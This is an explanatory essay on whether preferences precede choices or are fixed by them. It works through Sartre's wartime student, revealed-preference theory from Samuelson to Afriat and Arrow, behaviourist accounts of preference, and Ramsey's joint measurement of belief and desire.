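# Ranking and decision: do preferences come before choices, or do choices fix them?

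## What is the circle between ranking and choosing?

Decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to, usually describes a good choice as one that follows a ranking. A person orders the options from better to worse by their own judgment and takes the top one. Many economists and some philosophers hold instead that a person's choices determine the ranking. Accepting both ideas leads to a circle, because the choice then depends on the ranking and the ranking depends on the choice. Whether this circle is a problem bears on what a preference is, when a choice is reasonable, and how one person can find out what another wants.

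In *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who faced this circle during the Second World War. The student's father leaned towards collaboration with the Germans, his elder brother had died in the offensive of 1940, and his mother lived alone with him and for him. He could stay with her, or he could leave for England, join the Free French Forces and avenge his brother. Staying was sure to help his mother, while leaving might help a nation but might also end in a Spanish camp on the way or at a desk filling in forms. Moral doctrine did not help him choose, because Christian charity required him to love his neighbour without specifying whether that meant his mother or his fellow patriot. Kant's rule against treating people merely as means counted against both courses.

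So the student relied on his feelings. He would stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her, and otherwise he would go. Sartre asked how he could measure that love. A man may claim to love a friend enough to give up a certain sum of money for him, but he cannot prove it until he has given it up. The student can estimate his affection only once he has performed "an action by which it is defined and ratified". If he then uses the affection to justify the action, his reasoning is circular.

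Sartre conflates two claims of very different strength. The weaker claim is that nobody, including the student, can know how strong the student's love is until he acts, and the stronger is that there is no fact about its strength until then. Sartre does go on to assert the stronger claim ("feeling is formed by the deeds that one does"), and he needs it, because the weaker one implies only that the student doesn't know how strong his love is.

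### The argument in steps

Without the story, and leaving ties aside, the argument runs like this for any two options A and B.

1. A person chooses A over B well only if he or she chooses A because A ranks higher for that person.
2. A person can choose A because it ranks higher only if its ranking higher does not depend on that very choice.
3. Whether A ranks higher than B for a person depends on which of them the person chooses, and on nothing else.
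4. So, whenever a person chooses A over B, A's ranking higher depends on that very choice (from 3).
5. So nobody ever chooses A over B well (from 1, 2 and 4).

The argument is valid, and hardly anyone wants to accept its conclusion, so at least one premise must be rejected. People who take preferences to be states of mind that help to cause choices deny that the ranking depends only on the choice. Others deny that a good choice needs a ranking behind it. A few philosophers think that a decision can create the ranking it follows, which challenges the second premise. Sartre told the student, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent", and compared the choice to the work of a painter, whom nobody accuses of caprice for having no finished picture to copy. He thus keeps the third premise and rejects the first.

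### Options, menus and rankings

Suppose, to extend Sartre's example, that the student could also join a resistance group near home. Staying with his mother, joining the group and leaving for England are then his *options*, the things he can choose. A *menu* is the set of options available at one time, so if the group turns him away, his menu shrinks to two. A *preference* is a comparative attitude towards two options, such as "he prefers staying to leaving for England". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, subjective in that they belong to some agent. The dispute is over what makes it true that an agent has a preference.

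Preferences form a *ranking* when they are complete and transitive. They are *complete* if, for any two options, the student either prefers one or considers them equally good. They are *transitive* if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. A *choice function* is a rule that gives, for every menu, the option or options he chooses from it. The most obvious rule is to pick whatever is at least as good as everything else on the menu. Here is what that rule yields for three versions of the student.

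| Menu | He ranks staying above the group and the group above England | He prefers both staying and England to the group, but cannot compare them with each other | He prefers staying to the group, the group to England, and England to staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying, group | Staying | Staying | Staying |
| Group, England | Group | England | Group |
| Staying, England | Staying | Nothing | England |
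| All three | Staying | Nothing | Nothing |

The rule always picks an option for the student with a ranking. It picks nothing for the student with a gap in his preferences when both staying and England are on offer, and nothing from the full menu for the student with cyclic preferences. In general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule picks something from every menu exactly when the preferences are complete and free of cycles.

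A *utility function* assigns numbers to the options so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers. For the student with a ranking, 3, 2 and 1 would work as well as 100, 7 and −4, because only the order matters. Saying that he maximises utility in this sense therefore means that he chooses what he ranks highest, and implies nothing about pleasure or how much he wants anything.

The argument requires only a comparison between the chosen option and its rivals, not a full ranking. Someone who has to pick one of five objects, and knows she prefers one to the other four, doesn't need to rank the four. Sartre's student lacks that comparison between his two courses. This gap differs from a tie, because if he ranked the courses equal, he could toss a coin and feel that he had lost nothing.

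The circle does not arise for every kind of gap. Some gaps can be filled in only one way, most naturally because the person already has a preference but has not yet worked out what it is. If the student's love for his mother already outweighs everything else and he has not noticed, he can discover this by reflection and then act on it. Sartre's case requires a gap that the student could fill in more than one way, with nothing in him yet that settles which. There may also be gaps that nobody can fill, because the advantages on either side have no common basis for comparison. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between the death of one friend and the deaths of two acquaintances.

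### Meaning, explanation and justification

Most of the trouble in the numbered argument comes from the ambiguity of "because" and "depends". The claim that choosing presupposes ranking, or the reverse, may be about what a ranking is, what produced a choice, or what made the choice reasonable.

On one account of what preference means, for the student to rank staying above going to England is just for him to choose to stay when he could have gone. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice to rid economics of mental states, and later theorists worked out which patterns of choice a ranking can represent. If this definition is right and the student chooses only once, a listener learns no more from "he stayed because he preferred to" than from "he stayed".

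An explanation of his choice identifies what caused him to stay, which may have been love for his mother or fear of the Spanish camp. Fear would explain why he stayed, but it would do little to show that staying was a good choice.

Justification concerns what makes staying the reasonable thing for him to do. His mother's dependence on him might justify staying even if he in fact stayed out of fear, and in that case it would not explain his choice. Sartre's student was looking for justification, since he wanted to learn from his feeling which course he *ought* to take.

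These readings can hold independently, but a writer can shift from one to another without noticing, as Sartre does in his passage. He supposes that the affection justifies the action and that the action defines the affection. The first link concerns reasons and the second concerns meaning, so the claim that the circle is vicious needs further argument.

### The regress of deciding how to decide

The student might try to avoid the circle by ranking his options before he chooses. For that he needs a criterion, and Sartre describes him as torn between two: a morality of personal devotion, and a wider but more doubtful morality of service to a collective. Choosing one is itself a decision. If good decisions need rankings, he must first rank the two criteria by a further criterion, and he must already have decided on that one too.

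Philosophy Talk's *How Do Decisions Ever Get Made?* gives a more everyday example. A shopper picks the yummiest breakfast cereal because she has already decided to choose cereals by yumminess, and one can ask how she decided that. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, adds that a person must settle other things in advance too, such as whether he or she has thought of enough alternatives. People do stop somewhere in daily life, but the philosophical problem, as Lin states it, is to explain what would make it rational to stop.

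Asking for advice does not help either. Sartre points out that a student who consults a priest, whether one in the resistance or one who collaborates, has already decided what sort of advice he will get.

In this version, no ranking has to support itself, because each step relies on a new one, but the series of rankings never ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, a regress can count against a theory either by revealing some other fault in it or by being objectionable in itself. Both seem to apply here. A shopper who had to finish an endless series of decisions before breakfast would never eat, and one can recognise that fault without any view about infinity. Even with unlimited time, she would never reach a criterion that she had not had to choose. The likeliest way out is to deny that every good decision needs a ranking that the person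 has already decided on, as do views on which deciding gives reasons their weight.

### When the circle is vicious

Finding a circle proves little by itself. In *Circularity*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2020) sorts circles by their effect on the structure that contains them. Some lead to contradiction, such as a man saying "I am lying". Some allow several answers. Others fix one answer and are harmless. For example, if the black and white parts of a yin-yang symbol have equal areas, and the white area is 1 minus the black, then each is 1/2.

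The student's circle is one of those that leave matters open. Write *r* for the option he ranks highest and *c* for the option he chooses. Choosing well requires *c* = *r*, and the claim that choices settle rankings requires *r* = *c*. These are the same equation, and both staying and leaving satisfy it, so he faces no contradiction but gets no guidance. If he stays, staying ranks higher and he has chosen well, and the same is true of leaving if he leaves.

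Norton describes two things that can happen to an open circle. The chemist John Dalton needed the relative weights of atoms to work out the formula of water, and needed the formula to work out the weights. He settled on HO, and more than half a century passed before other evidence broke the circle and gave H₂O. Einstein, by contrast, found that he needed synchronised clocks to time light from one place to another, and needed the speed of light in one direction to synchronise the clocks. He concluded that no fact was missing and that he was free to stipulate an answer. Philosophers still dispute whether he was right.

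Sartre treats the student's case like Einstein's. Someone who thinks it is more like Dalton's will look for other facts about the student, such as what he dreads or would regret, that could settle the ranking before he acts. Most of the disagreement is about which comparison is right. The premise that a ranking depends on the choice "and on nothing else" rules out such facts from the start, and nothing in the student's story shows that the premise is true.

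Norton uses "vicious" only for circles that produce contradictions. Older logic books also applied it to circular arguments that merely fail to prove their conclusions, and that sense is more useful for questions of justification. Norton quotes Richard Kirwan's *Logick* of 1807, which condemns proofs that are mutual "under the same point of view", and an 1850 complaint about a moralist who explained our approval of an action by its rightness, and its rightness by our approval. Kirwan's phrase suggests that a circle between ranking and choosing is vicious when the same relation runs both ways between the same ranking and the same choice. If the student's staying is reasonable only because he ranks it higher, and his ranking it higher is reasonable only because he stays, he has no reason for either.

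By that test Sartre's own circle looks safe at first, since justification runs one way and definition the other. But a dispute about laws of nature suggests that such a difference protects a circle only if no principle connects the two links. On the Humean view, a law is just the pattern of particular events. The law helps to explain the events, yet the events make the law what it is. Humeans reply that the first explanation is scientific and the second metaphysical, so nothing explains itself. Marc Lange then proposed a principle that joins the two kinds of explanation and closes the circle again, and *Transitivity and Humeanism* (2023) defends the charge of circularity against a recent reply. Lange (2023) has since argued that Humeans face another circle, in which both links are metaphysical.

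If the student's ranking staying higher *is* his staying, then "I stay because I rank staying higher" amounts to "I stay because I stay". Sartre's charge of circularity therefore holds on this strict view of what the student's feeling is. The charge is weaker if the ranking consists in a long pattern of choices, because any single choice is only a small part of the pattern he would cite to support it.

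### Two harmless cases

Isaac Wilhelm, in *Explanatory Circles*, gives the standard example of a flagpole whose shadow can justify a belief about the pole's height but does not explain the height. Similarly, a choice can be evidence of a ranking without explaining it. A neighbour who watches the student stay concludes that he loves his mother, and the love explains why he stayed. Sartre's remark about the friend and the money also fits this pattern, because paying the money proves an affection that may have been there all along. The student will get the best evidence about his feelings only after he has acted on them, but his ignorance of his ranking until then does not make the ranking depend on the choice.

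In the other harmless case, the circle is spread over time. Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences*, argue that people often form a preference on the spot, influenced by passing circumstances, and later mistake it for a stable one and act on it. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change Through Choice*, use their term for this, "self-herding". People observe what they did before, infer that they must have liked it, and do it again. Monday's choice shapes a ranking and the ranking shapes Tuesday's choice, so no choice supports itself. The process is logically harmless, but the resulting ranking may still serve a person badly. In one experiment that Johansson and his co-authors cite, people thought about the digits of their social security numbers, and those digits then influenced how much they would pay for a bottle of wine.

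Wilhelm resists this way of dissolving circles. In one ecological model, the density of seagrass affects the size of the sediment grains around it, and grain size affects seagrass density. One can unroll the loop into grain size at one time, density at a later time, and so on, but Wilhelm argues that the unrolled model describes different, more specific events, and that the original loop is a real circle of explanation. He may be right about general tendencies. People tend to choose what they rank highly and to rank highly what they have chosen, and perhaps each tendency helps to explain the other. But the student's problem concerns one choice on one occasion, and to find a single event that helps to cause itself, Wilhelm has to borrow a story about a woman who travels back in time and shoots her younger self in the shoulder.

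A person can also deliberately build a ranking from earlier choices. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter of the book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, imagines a woman named Winifred who picks F over G, then G over H, and then has to choose between F and H. If she remembers both choices and understands what it is for one thing to rank above another, she can conclude that F ranks above H and choose accordingly. Rex, by contrast, chooses in a cycle and has no memory of his earlier choices to connect with the present one. According to the book, Rex has not ranked the three options.

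Winifred's method works from her third choice onwards. When she picked F over G, she had no earlier choices to consult, and we can't tell from the example whether she picked well. Sartre's student is in the same position, because he has never before had to choose between his mother and his country.

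## Can a ranking be built from choices alone?

Samuelson opened his 1938 article in *Economica* by objecting to a circular argument much like the student's. Earlier economists had treated utility as a quantity of pleasure. They would say a shopper bought tea instead of coffee because tea gave her more pleasure. By the 1930s economists had largely given up that psychology. Samuelson thought that without it, utility could explain behaviour only circularly, presumably because the only evidence that tea had more utility for her was that she bought it. He proposed to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and start from purchases.

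The third premise of the argument in the previous section was that a ranking depends only on what a person chooses. That premise would be untenable if nobody could construct a ranking from choices. Over the three decades after Samuelson's article, economists worked out exactly when this can be done.

### The weak axiom

In Samuelson's theory, a shopper's income and the prices she faces determine which bundles of goods she can afford. The theory takes as given only which bundle she buys at each combination of prices and income. If she buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, the first is "revealed preferred" to the second, as Samuelson later put it. His one assumption, now known as the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, is that if she buys bundle A when she could have afforded B, she never buys B when she could have afforded A.

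Suppose tea and coffee both cost €1 a cup, and she buys four teas and two coffees. She could have bought two teas and four coffees for the same €6. Later she buys two teas and four coffees. If the price of tea has risen to €2, she pays €8, and her earlier purchase would have cost €10, so she has kept to the axiom. If the price of coffee has risen to €2 instead, she has broken the axiom, because she pays €10 when she could have bought the earlier bundle for €8.

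Samuelson derived from this axiom almost every restriction on demand that economists had previously derived from utility maximisation (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009, *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*). In 1949 the economist Ian Little even suggested that if a person's behaviour is consistent, it must be possible to explain it by referring only to behaviour. Samuelson had doubts early on because he could not show that the axiom rules out inconsistencies involving three or more purchases.

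### Properties alpha and beta

The weak axiom of revealed preference can be applied to choices of any kind. In its general form, it requires that if a person chooses x from a menu that also contains y, she never chooses y while rejecting x when both are available. This version lets her choose several options from one menu, which means roughly that she would be content with any of them.

Amartya Sen showed in 1971 that the weak axiom is equivalent to two simpler conditions taken together. *Property alpha* requires that if a person chooses x from a menu, she also chooses x from any smaller menu that contains it. If Sartre's student would stay with his mother when he could also join the resistance group or leave for England, he would still stay if the group turned him away. *Property beta* requires that if someone chooses both x and y from a menu, she chooses both or neither from any larger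 menu that contains them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with friends who would choose either of two restaurants within walking distance. If they find they have a car and can reach two more, property beta allows them to drop both of the original restaurants, but not to drop one and keep the other.

Together, the two properties are equivalent to the axiom. Suppose she chooses x from one menu and y from another, and both menus contain both options. By alpha, she chooses both x and y from the menu {x, y}. The second menu includes that pair and she chooses y from it, so by beta she also chooses x from it, as the axiom requires. Conversely, anyone who breaks either property breaks the axiom.

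For someone who always picks exactly one option, beta adds nothing and the axiom reduces to alpha. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, explain what breaking alpha then involves. Someone picks a from {a, b, c} but b from {a, b}. She gets a if she faces all three at once, but b if she must first take or refuse c and refuses it. The outcome depends on how the decision is divided up. That looks like a defect, although Sen described cases in which people break alpha for good reasons, such as when a polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl.

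### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1959 that the weak axiom is enough to yield a ranking if the choice function covers every finite menu of the options. In that case, a person satisfies the axiom if and only if there is a ranking such that she always chooses all the top-ranked options on the menu and no others. Sen's 1971 paper showed that the choice function need only cover every menu of two or three options.

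The easier half of the proof shows that choosing by a ranking satisfies the axiom. Suppose she always chooses the highest-ranked options on a menu, and she once chose x when y was available. Then x ranks at least as high as y. If she chooses y from another menu that contains x, y ranks at least as high as everything on that menu. By transitivity x does too, so she also chooses x.

For the other half, we assume only the axiom and construct the ranking from it. Let "x is at least as good as y" mean that she chooses x from the menu {x, y}, whether or not she chooses y as well. This relation is complete because she always chooses something. To show it is transitive, suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z.

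1. Offer her all three. If z is among her choices, the axiom requires her to choose y too, because she chose y when only y and z were available.
2. If y is among her choices, the axiom requires her to choose x too, for the same reason.
3. So x is among her choices from the three, whatever else is.
4. She has now chosen x from a menu that contains z. By the axiom, she cannot take z and reject x when only those two are available, so she chooses x there. That is what "x is at least as good as z" means.

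On larger menus, she would break the axiom if she chose an option that loses to another on the menu when she compares just the two. She would also break it if she left out an option at least as good as everything else on the menu. So she chooses exactly the top options.

### Why the menu of three matters

Steps 1 to 3 rely on a choice from three options at once, and the theorem fails without it. Suppose someone chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. The student with cyclic preferences chose this way, with a for staying, b for the group and c for England. His choices satisfy the weak axiom because each pair of options appears together on only one menu, so he cannot reverse a choice. But they place a above b, b above c and c above a, and no ranking fits that cycle.

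Now add the menu {a, b, c}.

| His choice from {a, b, c} | The earlier choice that it contradicts |
|---|---|
| a | He took c and rejected a from {a, c} |
| b | He took a and rejected b from {a, b} |
| c | He took b and rejected c from {b, c} |

Any choice he makes from the three options breaks the axiom, even if he chooses two or all of them, because each option conflicts with an earlier choice.

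If he compares the options two at a time instead of choosing from all three at once, and sets the winner of the first comparison against the remaining option, he does reach a decision. But he ends up with c if he begins with a and b, a if he begins with b and c, and b if he begins with a and c. Arrow thought the basic problem was to make the final choice independent of the path to it, and he noted that transitivity guarantees this.

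### Houthakker's strong axiom

In the theory of demand, a shopper chooses from all the bundles she can afford, not from exactly three, so Samuelson could not add the missing menu without leaving that theory. He needed an axiom that directly excludes cycles of any length. Hendrik Houthakker supplied one in 1950, and Samuelson restated it as the *strong axiom of revealed preference*. Under this axiom, if a person's purchases reveal A to be better than B, B better than C, and so on down to Z, then they never reveal Z to be better than A.

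Houthakker proved that a shopper who satisfies his axiom at all prices and incomes behaves as if she were maximising a utility function. According to Bossert and Suzumura, Rose showed in 1958 that this axiom is equivalent to the weak axiom when there are only two goods, and Gale showed in 1960 that it is stricter when there are three or more. *Transitivity of preferences* concludes that with two goods, transitivity adds nothing that anyone could test against purchases.

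A version of Houthakker's axiom also works outside shops, for any collection of menus. Suppose a chain of choices leads from x to y, in that she chose x when some second option was available, chose the second when a third was, and so on to y. She violates the axiom if she chooses y and rejects x from the same menu. Suzumura proved in 1977 that a ranking fits her choices if and only if she satisfies the axiom. The student's three pairwise choices violate it even without the fourth menu, because they lead from a to b and from b to c, but he chose c over a.

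### Afriat's test

Houthakker's theorem still assumes that one knows what the shopper would buy at every combination of prices and income, which is an infinite amount of data. Sydney Afriat gave the first exact test for a finite list of purchases (Polisson and Renou, 2016, *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*). According to his 1967 theorem, purchases are consistent with maximising a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if they contain no cycle of revealed preference with a strict step (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). A step is strict when the bundle the shopper bought cost more than the one she passed over. A cycle without any strict step is allowed, because it may consist of ties.

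"Increasing" means that she always prefers having more. Without some such condition the theorem would be trivial, because a utility function that gives every bundle the same number is consistent with any purchases.

In the table below, a shopper buys one kilo of fruit for €2 on each of three days. The two rows for Wednesday are alternatives.

| Day | Apples, per kilo | Pears, per kilo | Oranges, per kilo | She buys |
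|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €2 | €1 | €3 | Apples |
| Tuesday | €3 | €2 | €1 | Pears |
| Wednesday, fails | €1 | €3 | €2 | Oranges |
| Wednesday, passes | €3 | €3 | €2 | Oranges |

On Monday she buys apples when she could have had a kilo of pears for €1, so she reveals that she prefers the apples to the pears. On Tuesday she reveals that she prefers the pears to the oranges. In the version that fails, on Wednesday she turns down apples at €1 and buys oranges, which completes a cycle with three strict steps. She passes the weak axiom because no two days contradict each other directly: she couldn't afford oranges on Monday, apples on Tuesday or pears on Wednesday. But she fails Afriat's test because of the cycle. No utility function fits her choices, since it would have to give apples a higher number than pears, pears a higher number than oranges, and oranges a higher number than apples.

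In the other version she cannot afford a kilo of apples or of pears on Wednesday, so her purchase of oranges does not complete the cycle. By Afriat's theorem a utility function must exist, and one can write it down. For a bundle of x kilos of apples, y of pears and z of oranges, let its utility be the smallest of these three numbers:

- 2x + y + 3z
- 3x + 2y + z − 1
- 6x + 6y + 4z − 4

A kilo of apples then has utility 2, a kilo of pears 1 and a kilo of oranges 0. Each line limits the utility of what she could afford on one day. The first line is a bundle's cost at Monday's prices, so nothing she could afford on Monday has a utility above 2, which is the utility of the apples. The second is the bundle's cost at Tuesday's prices, minus 1, which gives a limit of 1, the utility of the pears. The third is twice its cost at Wednesday's prices, minus 4, which gives a limit of 0, the utility of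 the oranges. So on all three days she bought the best she could afford.

Other functions fit her purchases equally well. The function above gives three kilos of oranges a utility of 2, the same as one kilo of apples. If we add 4x + 3y + z/2 as a fourth line and again take the smallest number, all three purchases remain the best available, but three kilos of oranges fall to 1.5, below the apples. She could never afford three kilos of oranges, so we cannot use her purchases to choose between the two functions. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, on Encyclopedia.pub, makes the general point that a finite set of choices can be consistent with a ranking without identifying it.

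### Choices that nobody makes

Afriat's theorem works with purchases that somebody actually made, but those purchases generally fit many rankings. To get a single ranking, Arrow's theorem needs a choice from every menu of two or three options, and nobody has made all those choices. With ten options there are 45 menus of two and 120 menus of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* notes that social scientists lack the resources to observe choices from all the menus they would need.

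More resources would not solve the whole problem. Even in the extended story, Sartre's student has only three options, which make three menus of two and one menu of three, and he will face just one of these menus. Once he has left for England, or his mother has died, nobody can return him to his original situation and offer him another menu. Researchers who observe a shopper week after week avoid this difficulty only by assuming that her preferences stay the same between observations. If her preferences change, she may break the axiom without being inconsistent at any one time.

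So a choice function has to describe what a person *would* choose. Rubinstein and Salant define it as specifying how the individual will respond to any choice situation he might face. Sen defended a step in this direction in 1973. Economists had usually assumed the weak axiom only for choices in the market. He argued that if they used it to interpret choices, and not as a hypothesis to be verified, they had no reason to restrict it to budgets. His argument is a good answer to the charge that Arrow's menus are arbitrary, but it gives up Samuelson's original advantage, since nobody has observed most of the choices from which the ranking now comes.

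It also changes the argument about the circle. The third premise now has to be that A's ranking above B depends on which of them the person *would* choose. It no longer follows that the ranking depends on the choice it is supposed to guide. If it was already true last week that the student would stay, then staying already ranked higher for him last week, and he can choose it because it ranks higher without circularity.

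It is hard to say what made it true last week. If his love for his mother did, the ranking rests on a state of mind and not on choices alone. If nothing about him made it true, as Sartre believes, then perhaps there was no fact about what he would choose, and Arrow's construction has nothing from which to build a ranking. An economist can avoid both answers by treating the disposition as basic. That is consistent, but it doesn't help the student, who is trying to find out what he is disposed to do.

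### Preference, tie or gap

Suppose the student stays. We can't tell from this one choice whether he prefers staying, ranks the two courses equally, or can't compare them. In the last two cases, he would have picked one because he had to do something.

Choice functions represent ties by letting a person choose more than one option, but the student cannot both stay in France and leave for England, so the "chosen" options must be something other than what he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as the options that a deliberating agent has not ruled out. Rubinstein and Salant interpret them as the options he picks under various circumstances that the model leaves out. On either reading, we need to know more than what the student did that day to identify his "chosen" options.

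Knowing that the student would be willing to do either does not yet show whether he ranks the two courses equal or cannot compare them. The philosopher Ruth Chang's small-improvement argument offers a way to tell. Suppose that staying also brought him an extra ration card. If he would now choose only to stay, he had ranked the courses equal, and the card made staying better. If he would still be willing to do either, he could not compare them. The test is controversial because it presupposes that he values the card, which is itself a claim about his preferences.

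Arrow's proof avoids this question because it derives completeness from the assumption that a person always chooses something. A student who cannot compare his mother with his country, but who would reliably stay because staying requires no journey, satisfies that assumption for this pair. The construction then ranks staying above England for him. Choices from more menus can sometimes reveal a gap in his ranking. Suppose he would choose either staying or England when those are the only options, but once staying with a ration card is also available, he would reject staying without one and still be willing to choose England. He then violates property beta. An observer could infer that no complete ranking fits his choices, but not how he ought to choose.

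### A theorem that runs both ways

Arrow's theorem is an equivalence, so one can work out the choices from the ranking, and the ranking from choices that satisfy the axiom. Houthakker concluded from his own result that the revealed-preference and utility approaches are "formally the same". Bossert and Suzumura remark that one could see this as a "pathetic collapse" of Samuelson's attempt to do without utility, though they add that economists should have expected it.

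The equivalence does not favour utility either. A whole number is even exactly when its last digit is even, so one can work out either fact from the other, but nobody thinks the digit makes the number even. We know which fact is more basic because we know what numbers and digits are, and we could not have learned it from the equivalence alone. Similarly, one needs a view about what preferences are to settle whether ranking or choice comes first.

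Samuelson's remarks support both views. In 1948 he wrote that the individual, by his market behaviour, "reveals his preference pattern—if there is such a consistent pattern". This suggests that the pattern exists before anyone observes the choices. In his Nobel lecture, however, he compared the economist to a physicist who describes a ball rolling down a slope "as if" it were minimising a certain quantity. The description helps the physicist predict the ball's path without implying that the ball deliberates. The comparison shows that a person's choices can fit a maximising formula even if the person has no ranking in mind. It does not show that people have no such ranking, and people often do deliberate.

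Rubinstein and Salant give an example of a man whose choices reveal the opposite of the ranking in his mind. He has clear desires, and we can even suppose that an ideal instrument measures how happy each option would make him. Because of a mental fault or a bad rule of thumb, he always chooses the option that would make him least happy. His choices satisfy the weak axiom, and Arrow's construction yields his own ranking in reverse. From his choices alone, an observer could not distinguish him from a man with the opposite desires who always gets what he wants. Anyone who defines preference by choice has to deny that the two men's preferences differ.

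## Does a preference explain a choice or only describe it?

People often explain choices by preferences. They say, for example, that a man went to a concert rather than the cinema because he preferred the concert. In 1934 the economist Alan Sweezy argued that such explanations are circular. He was criticizing the economist Irving Fisher's sentence "Each individual acts as he desires." Sweezy objected that we discover a person's desires only by watching what the person does, so Fisher's sentence amounts to "each individual acts as he acts" unless psychologists can test it independently.

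Murray Rothbard defended Fisher in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956). Rothbard thought we know, before we observe anyone in particular, that action has a purpose, unlike the movement of a stone or a planet. We need to observe the man's evening only to learn which purpose he had. So the general claim that desires move people and the particular claim that this man desired the concert rest on different grounds, and neither has to serve as its own evidence.

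This answers the charge of circularity, but the preference then explains very little about the choice. Rothbard also held that nobody can choose between two things without ranking them on a single scale. So whatever the man did would be what he ranked highest, and if he had gone to the cinema, we would have deduced the opposite ranking with equal confidence. On this view, saying that he preferred the concert adds only that he went to it on purpose. The view also rules out by definition a case like that of Sartre's student, who has to choose between his mother and his country but cannot compare them.

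### One choice or many

Rothbard's idea of *demonstrated preference* is that an actual choice shows what a person ranked higher at the moment of choosing. The name "revealed preference" would have suited him, but Samuelson had already used it for something different. Samuelson's method combines purchases from many occasions into one ranking, so it assumes that the shopper's ranking stays the same throughout. Rothbard complained that economists confuse this constancy with consistency. A shopper whose preferences form a cycle at one time is inconsistent, but one who takes tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday may have changed her mind.

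He is right about the assumption, but without it we can be sure of a person's ranking and still can't use it to predict anything. She makes one choice at a time, so on his view no series of choices can show an inconsistency, and we can't infer from Monday's ranking what she will buy on Tuesday. He refused to fill this gap with questionnaires, because people who don't have to act on their answers may value things differently, or lie.

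### Reversing the "because"

Other theorists gave up the claim that preferences cause choices. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa explained that a theorist assigns one gamble a higher utility than another because a person prefers it, and they warned readers not to say that the person prefers it because its utility is higher. Ken Binmore, in *Rational Decisions* (2008), made the same argument about preference and choice. In his view, a woman's choosing tea is our reason for saying that she prefers it. He calls the opposite view, that she chooses tea because she prefers it, the "causal utility fallacy".

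In this debate, *behaviourism* is the view that preferences only redescribe patterns of choice. It removes the circle between ranking and choosing, because the ranking depends on the choice but not the reverse. Behaviourists reject the premise that choosing well means choosing an option because it ranks higher, and hold that choosing consistently is enough.

Behaviourists, who identify preferences with choices, can't use a preference to explain a choice. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the example of a diner who picks the vegetarian dish. If preferring the dish just is picking it, the preference can't have caused the choice, because no event causes itself. Economists often offer preferences as causes of choices, so a behaviourist has to say they are speaking loosely.

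Behaviourists have a better case when they talk about many choices at once. Suppose the diner has ordered the vegetarian dish in forty restaurants. "He prefers vegetarian food" summarises all forty choices and leads us to expect the same in the forty-first. In *A Unificationist Defence of Revealed Preferences* (2020), Kate Vredenburgh argues that bringing many events under one pattern is a respectable kind of explanation, even if it doesn't identify a cause. Kepler's laws similarly unified the motions of the planets before anyone had a theory of gravity. Her defence answers the charge that such explanations are empty. But we still don't know whether the diner avoids meat out of conscience or to save money, so we don't know what he will order when somebody else is paying.

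Beck also discusses an attempt, which he traces to Vredenburgh and others, to show that a pattern of choices can be a cause. On the *interventionist* account of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else, would change the second. But the pattern includes the choice we want to explain, so nobody can change the whole pattern and then check whether that choice changes as a result. A pattern made up only of the diner's earlier meals could well influence his next one, through habit or memory, but that is a claim about his psychology, which behaviourists had hoped to leave out.

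### The umbrella

The philosophers Alexander Rosenberg and Daniel Hausman object that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows what the chooser believes. For example, Ann and Bea both leave their umbrellas at home. Ann hates getting wet but believes it will stay dry, while Bea loves walking in the rain and believes it will pour. They make the same choice even though their preferences about rain are opposite.

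We could work out Ann's preference if we knew that she expected dry weather, and we could work out that she expected dry weather if we knew that she hated getting wet. Each inference depends on the result of the other, so Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, concludes that the behaviourist's method is circular. Economists can sensibly take people's beliefs as given, but then they rely on the kind of mental state that behaviourists set out to eliminate.

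### Solving for both at once

Thirty years before Luce and Raiffa's book, the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed in *Truth and Probability* (1926) how to measure beliefs and preferences together. His method requires choices between gambles as well as between sure things. Suppose Ann's favorite outcome is walking home dry with her hands free, and her least favorite is getting soaked. We can give these outcomes the values 1 and 0.

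1. Find an event that she thinks is as likely as not. Offer her the best outcome if a coin lands heads and the worst if it lands tails, or the same gamble with heads and tails swapped. If she doesn't mind which she gets, and doesn't care about the coin for its own sake, she considers heads and tails equally likely.
2. Use the coin to measure how much she values other outcomes. If she is indifferent between carrying an umbrella and a toss between the best and the worst outcome, carrying an umbrella is worth 1/2. If she is indifferent between taking the bus and a toss between carrying an umbrella and the best outcome, the bus is worth halfway between 1/2 and 1, which is 3/4.
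3. Use these values to measure her belief about the weather. Setting out without an umbrella gives her the best outcome if it stays dry and the worst if it rains. If *p* is her degree of belief in rain, setting out is worth 1 − *p*. If she is indifferent between that and the bus, 1 − *p* = 3/4, so *p* = 1/4.

Leaving the umbrella at home fit many combinations of belief and preference. The extra choices narrow them down to one, as two equations can fix two unknowns that neither fixes alone. In Norton's terms, this is a circle that determines its answer.

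It does so only with the help of assumptions that nobody can infer from Ann's behaviour, including that she weighs each outcome by how likely she thinks it is and that an outcome is worth the same to her whatever the weather. Suppose instead that she thinks rain is as likely as not, but that everything matters half as much to her when it rains and one and a half times as much when it stays dry. Outcomes in the rain then have a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 in her decisions, and outcomes in dry weather have a weight of 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4. These are the same weights as before, so she makes the same choices with a different belief.

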